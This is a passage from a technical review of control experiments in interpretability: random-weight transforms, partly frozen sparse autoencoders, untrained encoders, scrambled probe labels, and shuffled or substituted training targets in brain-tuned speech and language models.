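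The units don't need to be designed or trained. Take m ReLU units whose weight vectors point in random directions. Each unit is active at exactly one of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and at exactly one of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Which two depends on which quarter of the plane its weight vector lies in, with the diagonals as boundaries. With three or more units, a linear probe can fit any labelling of the four inputs unless all the weight vectors fall in the same quarter. The probability of that is

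4 × (1/4)^m = 4^(1−m),

or 1 in 16 for three units, 1 in 256 for five and about 1 in 262,000 for ten. A researcher who fitted a ten-unit transform to brain recordings and saw accuracy rise from 75% to 100% on this task would have learned nothing about brains.

Random units do so well here because there are only two coordinates to combine. If the label depends on the product of two coordinates among 768, there are 294,528 possible pairs. A learned transform that has found the right pair still needs only four units. A random layer is not fitted to that pair, so it typically needs about as many units as there are possible pairs. A fair random control must therefore have the same width as the learned transform. If the learned transform wins at equal width, its training found useful directions to combine, though training on almost any informative target might have done the same.

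### What each random control keeps

Some of the best-known random controls in this field tested a probe without any transform. Burns and colleagues had proposed finding a "truth" direction in a language model's activations without labels, by requiring opposite answers for a statement and its negation. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) compared the resulting probe with probes that had random weights. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged about 75% accuracy, where most readers would have expected 50%. He also found more than 20 mutually perpendicular directions that were about as accurate as the learned one on most datasets. If the activations are already arranged so that most directions separate the classes, we can learn little about a direction from its high score.

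For a learned transform there are several things to randomise, and they answer different questions.

| Control | What is random | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained transform | Every weight of T | Encoder, width and form of T, probe |
| Partly frozen transform | One component of T | Encoder, T's training data and objective, training of the other components |
| Untrained encoder | Every weight of f | Inputs, full training of T on the new activations |
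| Permuted weights | The position of each trained weight within its matrix | The exact set of weight values, including outliers |

An untrained transform tests whether nonlinearity and width alone produce the gain. Freezing one component at random values and training the rest to adapt to it tests whether that component's learned values matter. An untrained encoder tests whether the procedure needs a trained model, or whether the statistics of the inputs are enough to produce the same result.

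Permuting the learned weights is a stricter control than drawing new ones, because it preserves any unusual values as well as the average size. But it can fail without the researcher noticing. If they shuffle whole units and shuffle the next layer's weights to match, the network still computes exactly the same function. To avoid this, they have to shuffle the entries within each matrix independently.

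Random directions can also be drawn from different distributions. Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Covariance-matched directions come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they tend to point where h varies most. They depend on the data, but only through its covariance. A learned transform that beats isotropic directions but not covariance-matched ones has learned little beyond which directions have high variance.

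### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the most thorough set of partly frozen controls. An SAE computes

z = φ(W_in h + b_in),  ĥ = W_out z + b_out,

where φ sets most entries of z to zero and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The rows of the input matrix W_in determine when each unit fires. The columns of the output matrix W_out are the directions from which the SAE rebuilds h. (SAE researchers call the two halves the encoder and the decoder.)

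The team compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen output matrix:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and the input matrix trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen output matrix:** the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen input matrix:** the firing patterns stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the output side train.

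They trained these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and on layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 32. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text, with 32 units per dimension of h (73,728 units for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama). The main comparisons used two current designs: BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which gives each unit its own threshold. All versions shared the same starting weights, data order and hyperparameters. They didn't tune the baselines separately, so the baselines may have been somewhat undertrained.

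For sparse probing, they selected units by label, as is usual, using either one or five per concept. The concepts covered professions, product categories, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics. Random guessing scores 0.50. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active units per token and three training seeds. Each baseline uses the starting distribution that worked best for it, which was covariance-matched for the frozen output matrix and isotropic for the other two.

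| SAE | Variance explained | Probe, 1 unit | Probe, 5 units | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen output matrix | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen output matrix | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen input matrix | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether changing an SAE's units can change one fact without changing others. In the running example, the experimenters replace some unit values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country of Paris but still output French as its language. A trained mask determines which units are replaced. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

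To measure interpretability, the team showed a language model the texts that most activated a unit and asked it to describe the unit. A second language model used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the unit. The soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The version with a frozen input matrix did much worse, with only about 30% of its units scoring above 0.7.

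Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes close on every measure. The frozen output matrix nearly ties on single-unit probing but loses by 17 points on causal editing. The soft-frozen baseline ties on causal editing but loses by 6 points on single-unit probing and by almost 13 with five units.

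The gap also varies with the layer. The best baseline trailed the trained BatchTopK SAE on single-unit probing by 2.9 points on Gemma's layer 12, 4.8 on layer 19 and 1.4 on Llama. For JumpReLU the gaps were 0.2, 7.7 and 3.0 points. Picking the best of five noisy baseline scores makes these gaps look smaller than they are. In the team's own significance tests, the trained SAE won all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on single-unit probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per condition, the remaining cases are weak evidence of equality. The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although a partly random SAE still does surprisingly well.

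### How random the frozen baselines are

A probe on an SAE reads z, which depends only on the input side. So in the baseline with a frozen output matrix, every weight between h and the probe is still trained, about 170 million of them in the Gemma case. Reconstructing h from random directions is a strange objective, but training on it still makes the input matrix capture a great deal about the activations. The score of 0.69 therefore shows that learned output directions add little to single-unit probing, but not what an untrained transform would score.

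The frozen input matrix comes closest to that. The probe reads random projections of h passed through learned thresholds and scores 0.638, which is 8 points below the trained SAE and retains about 62% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. This score is a better comparison than 0.69 for judging how much of a probe's success requires learned directions in the transform. It is still well above 0.50, probably because the procedure uses the labels to pick the best of 73,728 units. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that with tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

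The soft-frozen baseline has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Starting from a random unit vector d₀, training can reach

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u,

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to d₀. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so d₀ is nearly perpendicular to almost any feature direction one might name. Training can then set u close to that feature and give d a cosine of about 0.6 with it, some 30 times the typical random value. The team calculates that a soft-frozen direction has a vanishingly small chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature's direction at the start of training. That calculation rules out close alignment, but not the partial alignment that a probe could use.

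In a further experiment, the team tightened the constraint from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible new component from 0.6 to 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but single-unit probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Most of the probing and editing performance therefore doesn't depend on how far the output directions can move. The input matrix remained fully trainable and may well account for most of that performance.

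They had introduced the soft-frozen baseline because, after 5% of the steps in ordinary training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's output directions had hardly moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They suggest that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction by slightly adjusting random directions, without finding new ones.

The choice of random distribution mattered too. Replacing isotropic weights with covariance-matched ones in the frozen input matrix reduced variance explained on layer 12 from 0.475 to 0.112 for BatchTopK and from 0.609 to slightly below zero for JumpReLU. This may be because covariance-matched rows cluster around the few directions in which h varies most, so many units fire on the same tokens. A study that tried only covariance-matched weights would have reported a far weaker baseline.

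The paper also includes wholly untrained SAEs on the image model CLIP, but only to inspect which pictures activated individual units at four layers. Some trained units showed clearer concepts at two of the layers, but many trained units remained ambiguous at the other two. Probing a wholly untrained SAE with the same 73,728 units would be an easy addition to the language experiments and would separate the effect of the learned thresholds from that of width.

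### When a tie says more about the metric

If a random transform ties with a learned one, the learned transform may contain nothing relevant, or the metric may fail to detect what it contains. The causal-editing results include a clear example of the second problem. An edit that changes nothing gets no credit for the intended change and full credit for leaving other facts alone, so it should score about 0.5. On Gemma's layer 19, all the SAEs, trained or not, scored between 0.491 and 0.512.

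In one failed run on Llama, the JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen output matrix explained none of the variance, and probes on it scored exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At these layers the causal editing test hardly separates a working SAE from a failed one, so a tie on it isn't informative about SAEs.

Checking a metric requires a case where the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues built one from 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active in each example. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of units and correct sparsity, then counted how many true directions each recovered.

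When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units for every example, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When some features were far more common than others, as the team believes is true of real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

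An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss many features because some features are much more common than others. In the second setting, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, as calculated from the distribution the team used. An SAE that finds only those can explain much of the variance, and the rare features contribute too little to the training objective for the SAE to learn a unit for each. The features in this test were independent of each other, unlike those in a real network. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the most. Its advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one.

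The correct explanation of a tie matters less for an attribution claim, which is a claim that learned content caused a gain on a particular metric. If a random transform of the same size produces the same gain, the gain didn't require that content, whatever else the trained transform learned. Showing that SAEs learn nothing meaningful would require a metric known to respond when they do. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and don't make this broader claim.

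### Trained transforms on untrained encoders

The random-encoder control leaves the transform alone and randomises the model beneath it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary TopK SAEs on language models from the Pythia series, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model:

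- The "step-0" version is the model exactly as it was before training.
- In the re-randomised version, new weights come from normal distributions with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix.
- Another version is re-randomised in the same way but keeps the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the input.
- The last version keeps all the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time it occurs, so that no token has a stable representation.

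Step-0 weights remove every effect of training, including changes in the size of the weights. Re-randomising keeps the trained sizes and removes only the arrangement of the weights. Keeping the trained embeddings preserves the information learned about single tokens. The noise version tests the scoring method, since a sound method should score it at chance.

The interpretability test resembled the one above: a large language model judged whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activate a unit. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored relatively low. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar between trained and randomised models. The re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did, which Heap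 and colleagues tentatively attribute to the size of the weights. With only a step-0 control, the learned arrangement would have seemed to matter more than it does.

One measure did separate the models, namely how widely each unit's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later units respond to more abstract properties. In randomised models it stayed lower and didn't increase, so their units mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, which made them easy to describe and score well on. The team suggests that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that a random network preserves or even amplifies this sparsity. They use toy models to show that both are plausible, but don't decide between them.

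This fits earlier findings, discussed by Heap and colleagues, that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from randomly initialised ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare or tied to any single token, so a random network has less structure in its input to pass on.

The study trained no probes, so it provides only indirect evidence about probe gains. Units that respond to single words would still help with many probing tasks. A unit that fires on "dreadful" is a decent predictor of a negative film review, and a probe on a few dozen such units is in effect a list of words that predict the label. An SAE might therefore improve a sparse probe on a random network for the same reason as on a trained one. Tasks whose labels depend on word order or context would be more likely to reveal a difference between the two networks.

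Applying this control to a gain takes four scores, because the baseline changes as well. With f₀ as the random encoder and T₀ as a transform trained on its activations, the comparison is

[score on T(f(x)) − score on f(x)] − [score on T₀(f₀(x)) − score on f₀(x)].

A random encoder often starts from a lower baseline and so has more room to improve. If a transform adds 10 points to a random encoder at 60% and 4 points to a trained one at 90%, it has removed a quarter of the errors in the first case and 40% in the second. The difference in points can then suggest the opposite of the difference in errors, so a careful report gives all four scores. (Researchers who fit maps between two models use random networks for a similar purpose.)

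### Dominant directions and misleading reconstruction scores

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows another problem with comparing reconstruction between trained and random encoders. Trained language models produce extremely large values at a few positions, often the first token of a text, so most of the variance in h can lie along one direction, the first principal component. At layer 6 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the first principal component accounted for 92% of the variance, compared with about 4% in three untrained copies of the model.

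Suppose that SAEs explain 95% of the variance in both the trained and the untrained model. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of the missing 5% lies in the other directions. In the trained model, those directions hold only about 8% of the variance, so the SAE misses roughly two thirds of it. In the untrained model, the SAE misses only about a twentieth. The SAE on the trained model therefore does much worse outside the dominant direction, despite having the same overall score. In actual measurements, SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

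The size of the effect depends on how many text beginnings the sample includes, so one can't simply use these percentages to correct the comparisons by Heap and colleagues. But the effect does make similar variance explained poor evidence that SAEs do equally well on trained and random models. The large values also matter when choosing how to randomise an encoder. Research cited in the same paper traces them to individual weights in early layers. Drawing new weights from a normal distribution with the same variance will rarely produce such outlier weights, whereas permuting the weights keeps them but moves them to places where they may have a different effect.

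### Random units and random directions

The same paper compares selected and randomly chosen SAE units, and in this comparison only the choice of units is random. Across four classification tasks, probes on the 20 units most informative about the label averaged 74% to 81%, depending on which of eight language models was used. Probes on 20 randomly chosen active units averaged 46% to 48%, and probes on the full activation scored 79% to 86%. Guessing would score about 35%, because the tasks have two, four, two and six roughly balanced classes.

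So choosing units using the labels adds around 30 points. The frozen-input baseline of Korznikov and colleagues instead keeps the selection and randomises the weights that decide when units fire, which lowered performance by 8 points with a single unit. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks, the number of units and the models differ, but they suggest that selection contributes a good deal to sparse probes' performance. Testing every combination of trained or random weights and selected or random units on the same tasks would show how much.

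A random direction also served as a control for the paper's proposed repair, which removes the dominant direction from h before the SAE processes it and adds it back afterwards. The repair gives the SAE one extra number, as does removing and restoring a random direction. On DINOv2, an image model, the unexplained share of the remaining variance was 34.3% without the repair, 34.4% with a random direction and 33.3% with the dominant one.

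The difference was much larger for crosscoders, which are SAEs that take activations from two sources at once, such as two layers. When training started from another random seed, 2.7% to 3.7% of the 50 most important units recurred in the standard version, compared with 1.3% to 3.3% with a random direction and 83% to 93% with the dominant direction. The random control therefore rules out the extra number as the cause. Applying the repair to ordinary SAEs hardly helped probes. Averaged over the four classification tasks, accuracy with 20 selected units changed by less than one percentage point in every language model.

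## Controls with shuffled or substituted training targets

A random transform lacks all the effects of training, so it can't isolate the effect of the target. To do that, a researcher trains the transform fully, but on the wrong targets. If she has fitted an encoder to brain recordings, she can repeat the fit with each recording matched to the wrong stretch of audio (a shuffled-target control) or with another model's activations in place of the recordings (a substituted-target control). "Shuffled" can also refer to an older control that scrambles the probe's labels and leaves the transform unchanged.

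### Scrambling the probe's labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a strong probe can learn almost any task from a representation that merely identifies the input word. One of their tasks was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For its control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn at roughly the tags' real frequencies, and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. These labels don't depend on grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

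On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, which a probe can only learn by memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy to 97.2% on the real tags and 80.6% on the random ones.

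Accuracy on random tags may depend on the model as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer, and a prompting probe, in which a trained prefix placed before the sentence leads GPT-2 itself to output the tag.

| Encoder | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
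|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Hidden layer | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | Hidden layer | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |

Every probe did much worse on the random tags when GPT-2 had random weights, so the representation contributes a good deal to memorisation. The prompting probe seems to learn the least by itself, since on the random model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), yet it has the lowest selectivity on the trained model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an untrained network made the random tags slightly easier to learn, at 75.7% against 71.2% for ELMo's first layer. The results may differ because that network still received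 ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's parameters.

Suppose a transform T raises accuracy on the real tags from 90% to 93% and leaves accuracy on the random tags at 70%. Selectivity rises from 20 to 23 points, which suggests that the probe isn't simply memorising more words. It doesn't show what T learned, because the control task uses the same T for the real and random tags, whether T was fitted to brain recordings, another model or noise. Testing where T's content came from requires training T again.

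### Scrambling the transform's targets

Suppose the transform is trained on pairs of an input xᵢ and a target tᵢ, such as a clip of speech and the brain response to it. The shuffled-target control trains a second transform on xᵢ and t_π(i), where π is a random reordering. A new probe then learns the correct labels from each transform's output. Both transforms see the same inputs and the same set of targets, with the same averages, variances and correlations between voxels (the small cubes into which a brain scan divides the brain). The architecture, optimiser, learning rate and number of updates can also stay the same, so that only the pairing of inputs and targets differs. If the probe's improvement persists with the second transform, it didn't depend on the correct pairing.

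What a transform learns from shuffled targets depends on its form. With a frozen encoder and a linear map fitted by least squares, the weights for one target are

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀt,

where the rows of X are the n centred representations and t lists the target's values. After shuffling, t has no systematic relation to X, so w averages to zero over many shuffles and varies around zero with covariance

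σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ ≈ σ²Σ⁻¹/n,

where σ² is the variance of the target and Σ is the covariance matrix of h. These weights are random but tend to be largest in the directions where h varies least. The same output would result from first whitening h (rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance) and then projecting it onto a random direction. With this kind of transform, the shuffled-target control is thus a random-transform control in disguise.

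The control transform can improve a probe by itself. With thousands of fairly independent targets, its random projections together preserve the whole whitened representation, and whitening changes how a probe's weights are penalized. Training a probe directly on whitened h would test whether whitening alone produces a gain.

Fine-tuning an encoder is less predictable. During training, a temporary linear layer, the projection head, predicts the target from the encoder's output. Let p(x) be its prediction. If the shuffled target is unrelated to x, the expected squared error is

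E‖p(x) − t‖² = E‖p(x) − t̄‖² + E‖t − t̄‖²,

where t̄ is the average target. No network can change the second term, so the best possible prediction is t̄ for every input. The head can achieve this by setting its weights to zero and using only its constant term, without any change in the encoder. The encoder can also achieve it by giving the same output for every input, which would destroy everything a probe needs. Real training sets are small enough for a large network to memorise as well, and it may overwrite useful features while memorising which clip goes with which scan.

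### How the shuffled control can flatter the real transform

Tuning an encoder on shuffled targets can leave it almost unchanged or badly damage it, depending on the learning rate and training length. If it damages the encoder, the real transform looks good by comparison. Suppose a probe scores 70% on the original encoder, 71% after tuning on real targets and 60% after tuning on shuffled ones. The real targets beat the shuffled ones by 11 points but improve on the original encoder by only one. A paper that reported only the two tuned encoders would make this negligible gain look large, so the comparison has to include the original encoder as a no-transform baseline.

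Training length is hard to match fairly. Researchers usually stop training when the error on held-out data stops falling. With shuffled targets, that error may hardly fall, so the same rule would stop the control almost at once and leave the encoder close to the original. Running the control for as many epochs as the real transform matches the amount of training but gives the encoder far more time to memorise noise. It would help to report both versions and how far each run moved the encoder from its starting weights.

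The projection head complicates the real condition too. If W holds the head's weights and b its constant term, the gradient that reaches the representation is

2Wᵀ(Wh + b − t).

When a linear map from h already predicts the target well, the head can learn that map by itself, which leaves little error to train the encoder, so the encoder hardly changes. Researchers usually discard the head before probing, and with it most of what was learned during training. A lack of improvement in the probe would then not be evidence that the target was uninformative. Probing the head's output as well as the encoder's would show where the learning occurred.

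In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word keeps the same random tag, so the probe can learn the labels. One could apply the same idea to a transform by training it to predict an untrained network's outputs on the same inputs. These targets are arbitrary but depend on the input in a fixed way, so an encoder can learn them without memorising individual examples. None of the brain-tuning studies below includes this control.

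### Items, blocks, shifts and categories

The simplest shuffle moves each target separately. This is usually fine for photographs shown in random order, but for brain recordings made during continuous speech it removes too much, because it also destroys the similarity between neighbouring targets. Functional MRI measures a slow response that peaks about six seconds after a stimulus (Merlin and Toneva, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, 2026), so images taken two seconds apart resemble each other. The inputs also overlap. If each image is paired with the previous 16 seconds of audio, successive inputs share 14 seconds.

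After an item shuffle, nearly identical clips have unrelated targets, so the control is much harder to fit than the real data for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. A transform trained on the real targets could also beat the control by picking up an uninteresting feature that changes slowly, such as the speaker's voice. Shuffling whole stretches of the recording, rather than individual items, avoids most of this.

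| Permutation | What moves | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Each target separately | The set of target values | Destroys smoothness over time |
| Block | Runs of consecutive targets | Smoothness within each run | Breaks at the boundaries; short blocks resemble an item shuffle |
| Circular shift | The whole series, with the end wrapped round to the start | Nearly all structure over time | Few distinct versions; a short shift leaves the pairing almost intact |
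| Category | All targets of one category, to another category | Consistency within each category | Categories may stay as easy to separate as before |

Shuffling in blocks of ten images separates one neighbouring pair in ten, compared with one in a hundred for blocks of a hundred. Swapping blocks within one story still pairs every clip with responses to the same speaker and often the same topic, while swapping them between stories removes that link as well.

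A circular shift has to be longer than the audio window and the brain's response combined. In a run of 300 images, excluding shifts of up to 20 images in either direction leaves 259 possible shifts. Neighbouring shifts give almost the same pairing, so far fewer than 259 are independent, which limits how small a permutation p-value can meaningfully be.

A narrower test is to permute the categories, so that T learns, for example, to map photographs of dogs to brain responses to cars and photographs of cars to responses to chairs. Each category's photographs still end up in their own region, so a probe can separate dogs from cars about as well as before. If this control reproduces the gain, grouping the photographs by category was enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the gain may have depended on which categories the brain treats as similar. The permuted targets are also learnable, so training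 on them is less likely to damage an encoder.

### Brain-tuning three speech models

*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, by Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, has one of the fullest sets of target controls. The encoders were Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder half of Whisper, each with about 90 million parameters and 12 layers. The first two were trained on about 960 hours of audio without transcripts, and Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text.

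The brain data came from eight people who each listened to 27 stories, 6.4 hours in all, while a scanner took 11,543 images of their brains. The team kept the 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person with the most reliable signal, from the auditory cortex and regions that process language. They averaged the encoder's output over each audio window, added a linear projection head, and trained the encoder and head to predict the voxels with a squared-error loss. They tuned a separate copy of each encoder for each listener, using 24 of the 27 stories for training.

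For evaluation, they trained linear probes on every layer and averaged the scores over layers and listeners. For speech recognition, they retrained the whole model instead. The paper plots its task scores but doesn't list the numbers, so the order of the conditions is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. The last column below applies only to Wav2vec2.0.

| Task | What the model predicts | Brain targets, against no tuning | Text-model targets, against no tuning |
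|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence type | One of 3 groups of sentences in a speech corpus | Among the two largest gains | Gain; Llama 2 slightly ahead of brain |
| Phonemes | Which of 39 speech sounds occur | Among the two largest gains | Gain; Llama 2 slightly ahead of brain |
| Sequence understanding | One of 46 requested actions, such as setting an alarm | Gain | No reported gain |
| Word identity | One of 35 spoken commands | Gain | No reported gain |
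| Speech recognition | The transcript | Gain | No reported gain |
| Emotion | One of 6 emotions | Slight gain for one encoder, slight loss for two | No reported gain |

For the shuffled-target control, the team permuted the fMRI data in blocks and trained encoders on it for the same number of epochs with the same settings. These encoders generally did worse on the tasks than the original ones and were much worse at predicting new brain recordings. The paper doesn't give the block length.

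This result rules out the possibility that tuning on any data with the statistics of fMRI would help. But because tuning on shuffled targets made the models worse, the gap between real and shuffled targets overstates the benefit of the real ones. The original encoder is a safer baseline, and the brain-tuned models outperformed it on five of the six tasks.

The flat result from training on the stories' audio alone, mentioned in the first section, comes only from Wav2vec2.0, with that encoder's own training objective. (The same comparison serves as a data-matched baseline.)

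The first substituted target came from Whisper Medium, a speech model with about 800 million parameters. Training to predict its decoder activations gave scores equal to or better than those of the original encoders, but generally below those from training on brain data. This counts against the view that any rich, learnable target would work as well as brain data. The test is weaker for the Whisper encoder, because the target came from a larger Whisper model and may have contained little information that the encoder lacked.

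### Would any semantic target do?

For the second substitution, the team ran transcripts of the same stories through GPT-2 Medium and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tuned Wav2vec2.0 to predict these text models' activations. Both targets improved the sentence-type and phoneme probes, the two tasks on which brain-tuning had helped most. On both tasks, tuning on Llama 2's activations worked slightly better than tuning on the brain recordings.

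Moussa, Klakow and Toneva take this as support for their conclusion that brain-tuning adds semantic understanding. They reason that text models represent meaning well, so the tasks these models improve must be the ones that benefit most from meaning, and brain-tuning brings its largest gains on those same tasks.

The same result also fits the rival explanation from the first section, that the encoder would have learned the same thing from any informative target. Brain recordings may well help an encoder learn about meaning, but perhaps no more than a text model does. On the two tasks with the largest gains, at least, the brain target gave no benefit beyond that of the text target.

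These two tasks also may not measure meaning. The designers of a speech corpus chose the three sentence types for their coverage of dialects and speech sounds, and a phoneme probe predicts which sounds occurred in a clip. A text model's activations largely identify the words, and the words largely determine the sounds, so a text target could improve phoneme prediction without teaching the encoder anything about meaning. If this were the full explanation, though, text targets should also have improved prediction of word identity, and they didn't.

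The best evidence for something specific to brains comes from the other tasks. Recognizing that "wake me up at eight" calls for an alarm requires some understanding, and there brain targets helped while text targets apparently did not. This result deserves more attention than the paper gives it. However, the text-model comparison covers only one of the three encoders, and the team trained the text-model versions differently, for 200 epochs, because they learned more slowly. So it's hard to tell whether the brain data contained something extra or only suited the training procedure better.

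Brain-tuning consistently and substantially improved Whisper's probe scores, but did not significantly improve its ability to predict activity in language regions. If becoming more brain-like caused the gains, one would expect both to improve. Whisper's remaining match with those regions did depend less on low-level features of sound after brain-tuning, which partly answers this objection.

The original Whisper encoder also often scored close to always guessing the most common class, which is surprisingly poor for a model trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. Its representations probably contained the information but the probe could not extract it, possibly because Whisper always takes 30 seconds of input, so a one-second command comes with 29 seconds of padding. If the information was already there, part of Whisper's gain would come from tuning that made it easier to read.

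Two further experiments would separate the readings better. The first would remove from the brain recordings everything that a linear map from Llama 2's activations can predict, then tune on the remainder. If a gain survived, it would be good evidence that the brain data contribute something of their own. The second would blur the text target over time like an fMRI signal and add noise until it is as unreliable as the brain target. The text target currently has the advantage of being clean, so it is rather impressive that the noisy fMRI recordings come so close to it.

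### More listeners, and no shuffled control

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, extended the method by tuning one model on several people at once. They used the three listeners with the most data, about 16 hours of stories each, and projected their scans onto a common map of the brain so that a single head could predict all of them. They trained only a small set of added weights, 0.625% of the total, which limits the damage tuning can do. The encoders were Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT.

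The method predicted brain activity well, which was its main aim. For people whose data was not used in the tuning, the tuned models needed about a fifth of the recordings to match the original models. Models tuned to predict Llama 2's activations also improved at predicting brain activity, but levelled off below the brain-tuned models. Tuning on the audio alone made no difference. Training on brain data would be expected to help most with predicting brain data, so these results have little bearing on where probe gains come from.

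Moussa and Toneva kept only the phoneme and sentence-type tasks for the probes. Brain-tuned models never did worse than the original encoders, and their scores rose with the amount of data until they matched but did not exceed those of the Llama 2 version. This closed the small gap from the earlier study. BrainWavLM's probes for word meaning, described in the first section, had produced a similar tie.

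The tie is limited evidence because the study covers only the two tasks on which text targets were already known to help. It leaves out sequence understanding and word identity, where brain data had looked distinctive. The study also has no condition with shuffled recordings. The audio-only version is enough to rule out an effect of further training on the same audio, but not an effect of the new objective itself, since predicting thousands of smooth, correlated signals differs from Wav2vec2.0's own training. Because so few weights were adjustable, a shuffled run would probably have harmed the model less than in the earlier study and so made a fairer comparison.

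### Removing brain information from language models

Merlin and Toneva tested whether brain-like structure helps a language model by trying to remove it. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters on ordinary language modelling and a second objective at the same time. For the second objective, a head was trained to predict fMRI recordings of people reading, while a reversed gradient changed the encoder to make those predictions worse. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show.

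Their control, the "brain preserving" model, went through the same adversarial training but with the fMRI images in permuted order. They compared the two versions with probes on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and discourse, and counted how often one version significantly beat the other. They included only models whose fit to the brain had clearly fallen without a significant loss in language modelling.

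Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the control won significantly more often than the misaligned version. The result was weaker for GPT-2, with p = 0.055 on *Harry Potter* and no consistent pattern on the radio stories. The procedure had significantly reduced GPT-2's fit to the brain for only three people on the radio stories, so a weak effect there is what one would expect if the intervention was responsible. A win counts the same however small the difference, so these results don't show how much ability the models lost.

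The permuted control only partly accounts for the side effects of adversarial training. When the images are out of order, the head has almost no real relationship to learn, so the reversed gradient removes almost nothing. With correct pairing, it removes whatever in the text predicts brain activity, which surely includes a lot of ordinary information about words, grammar and topic. Losing that information will make a grammar probe less accurate whether or not brains also use it. Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is critical for linguistic competence. To support that, they would need a control with a substituted target, such as one that removes an equal amount of information that predicts some other signal related to language.

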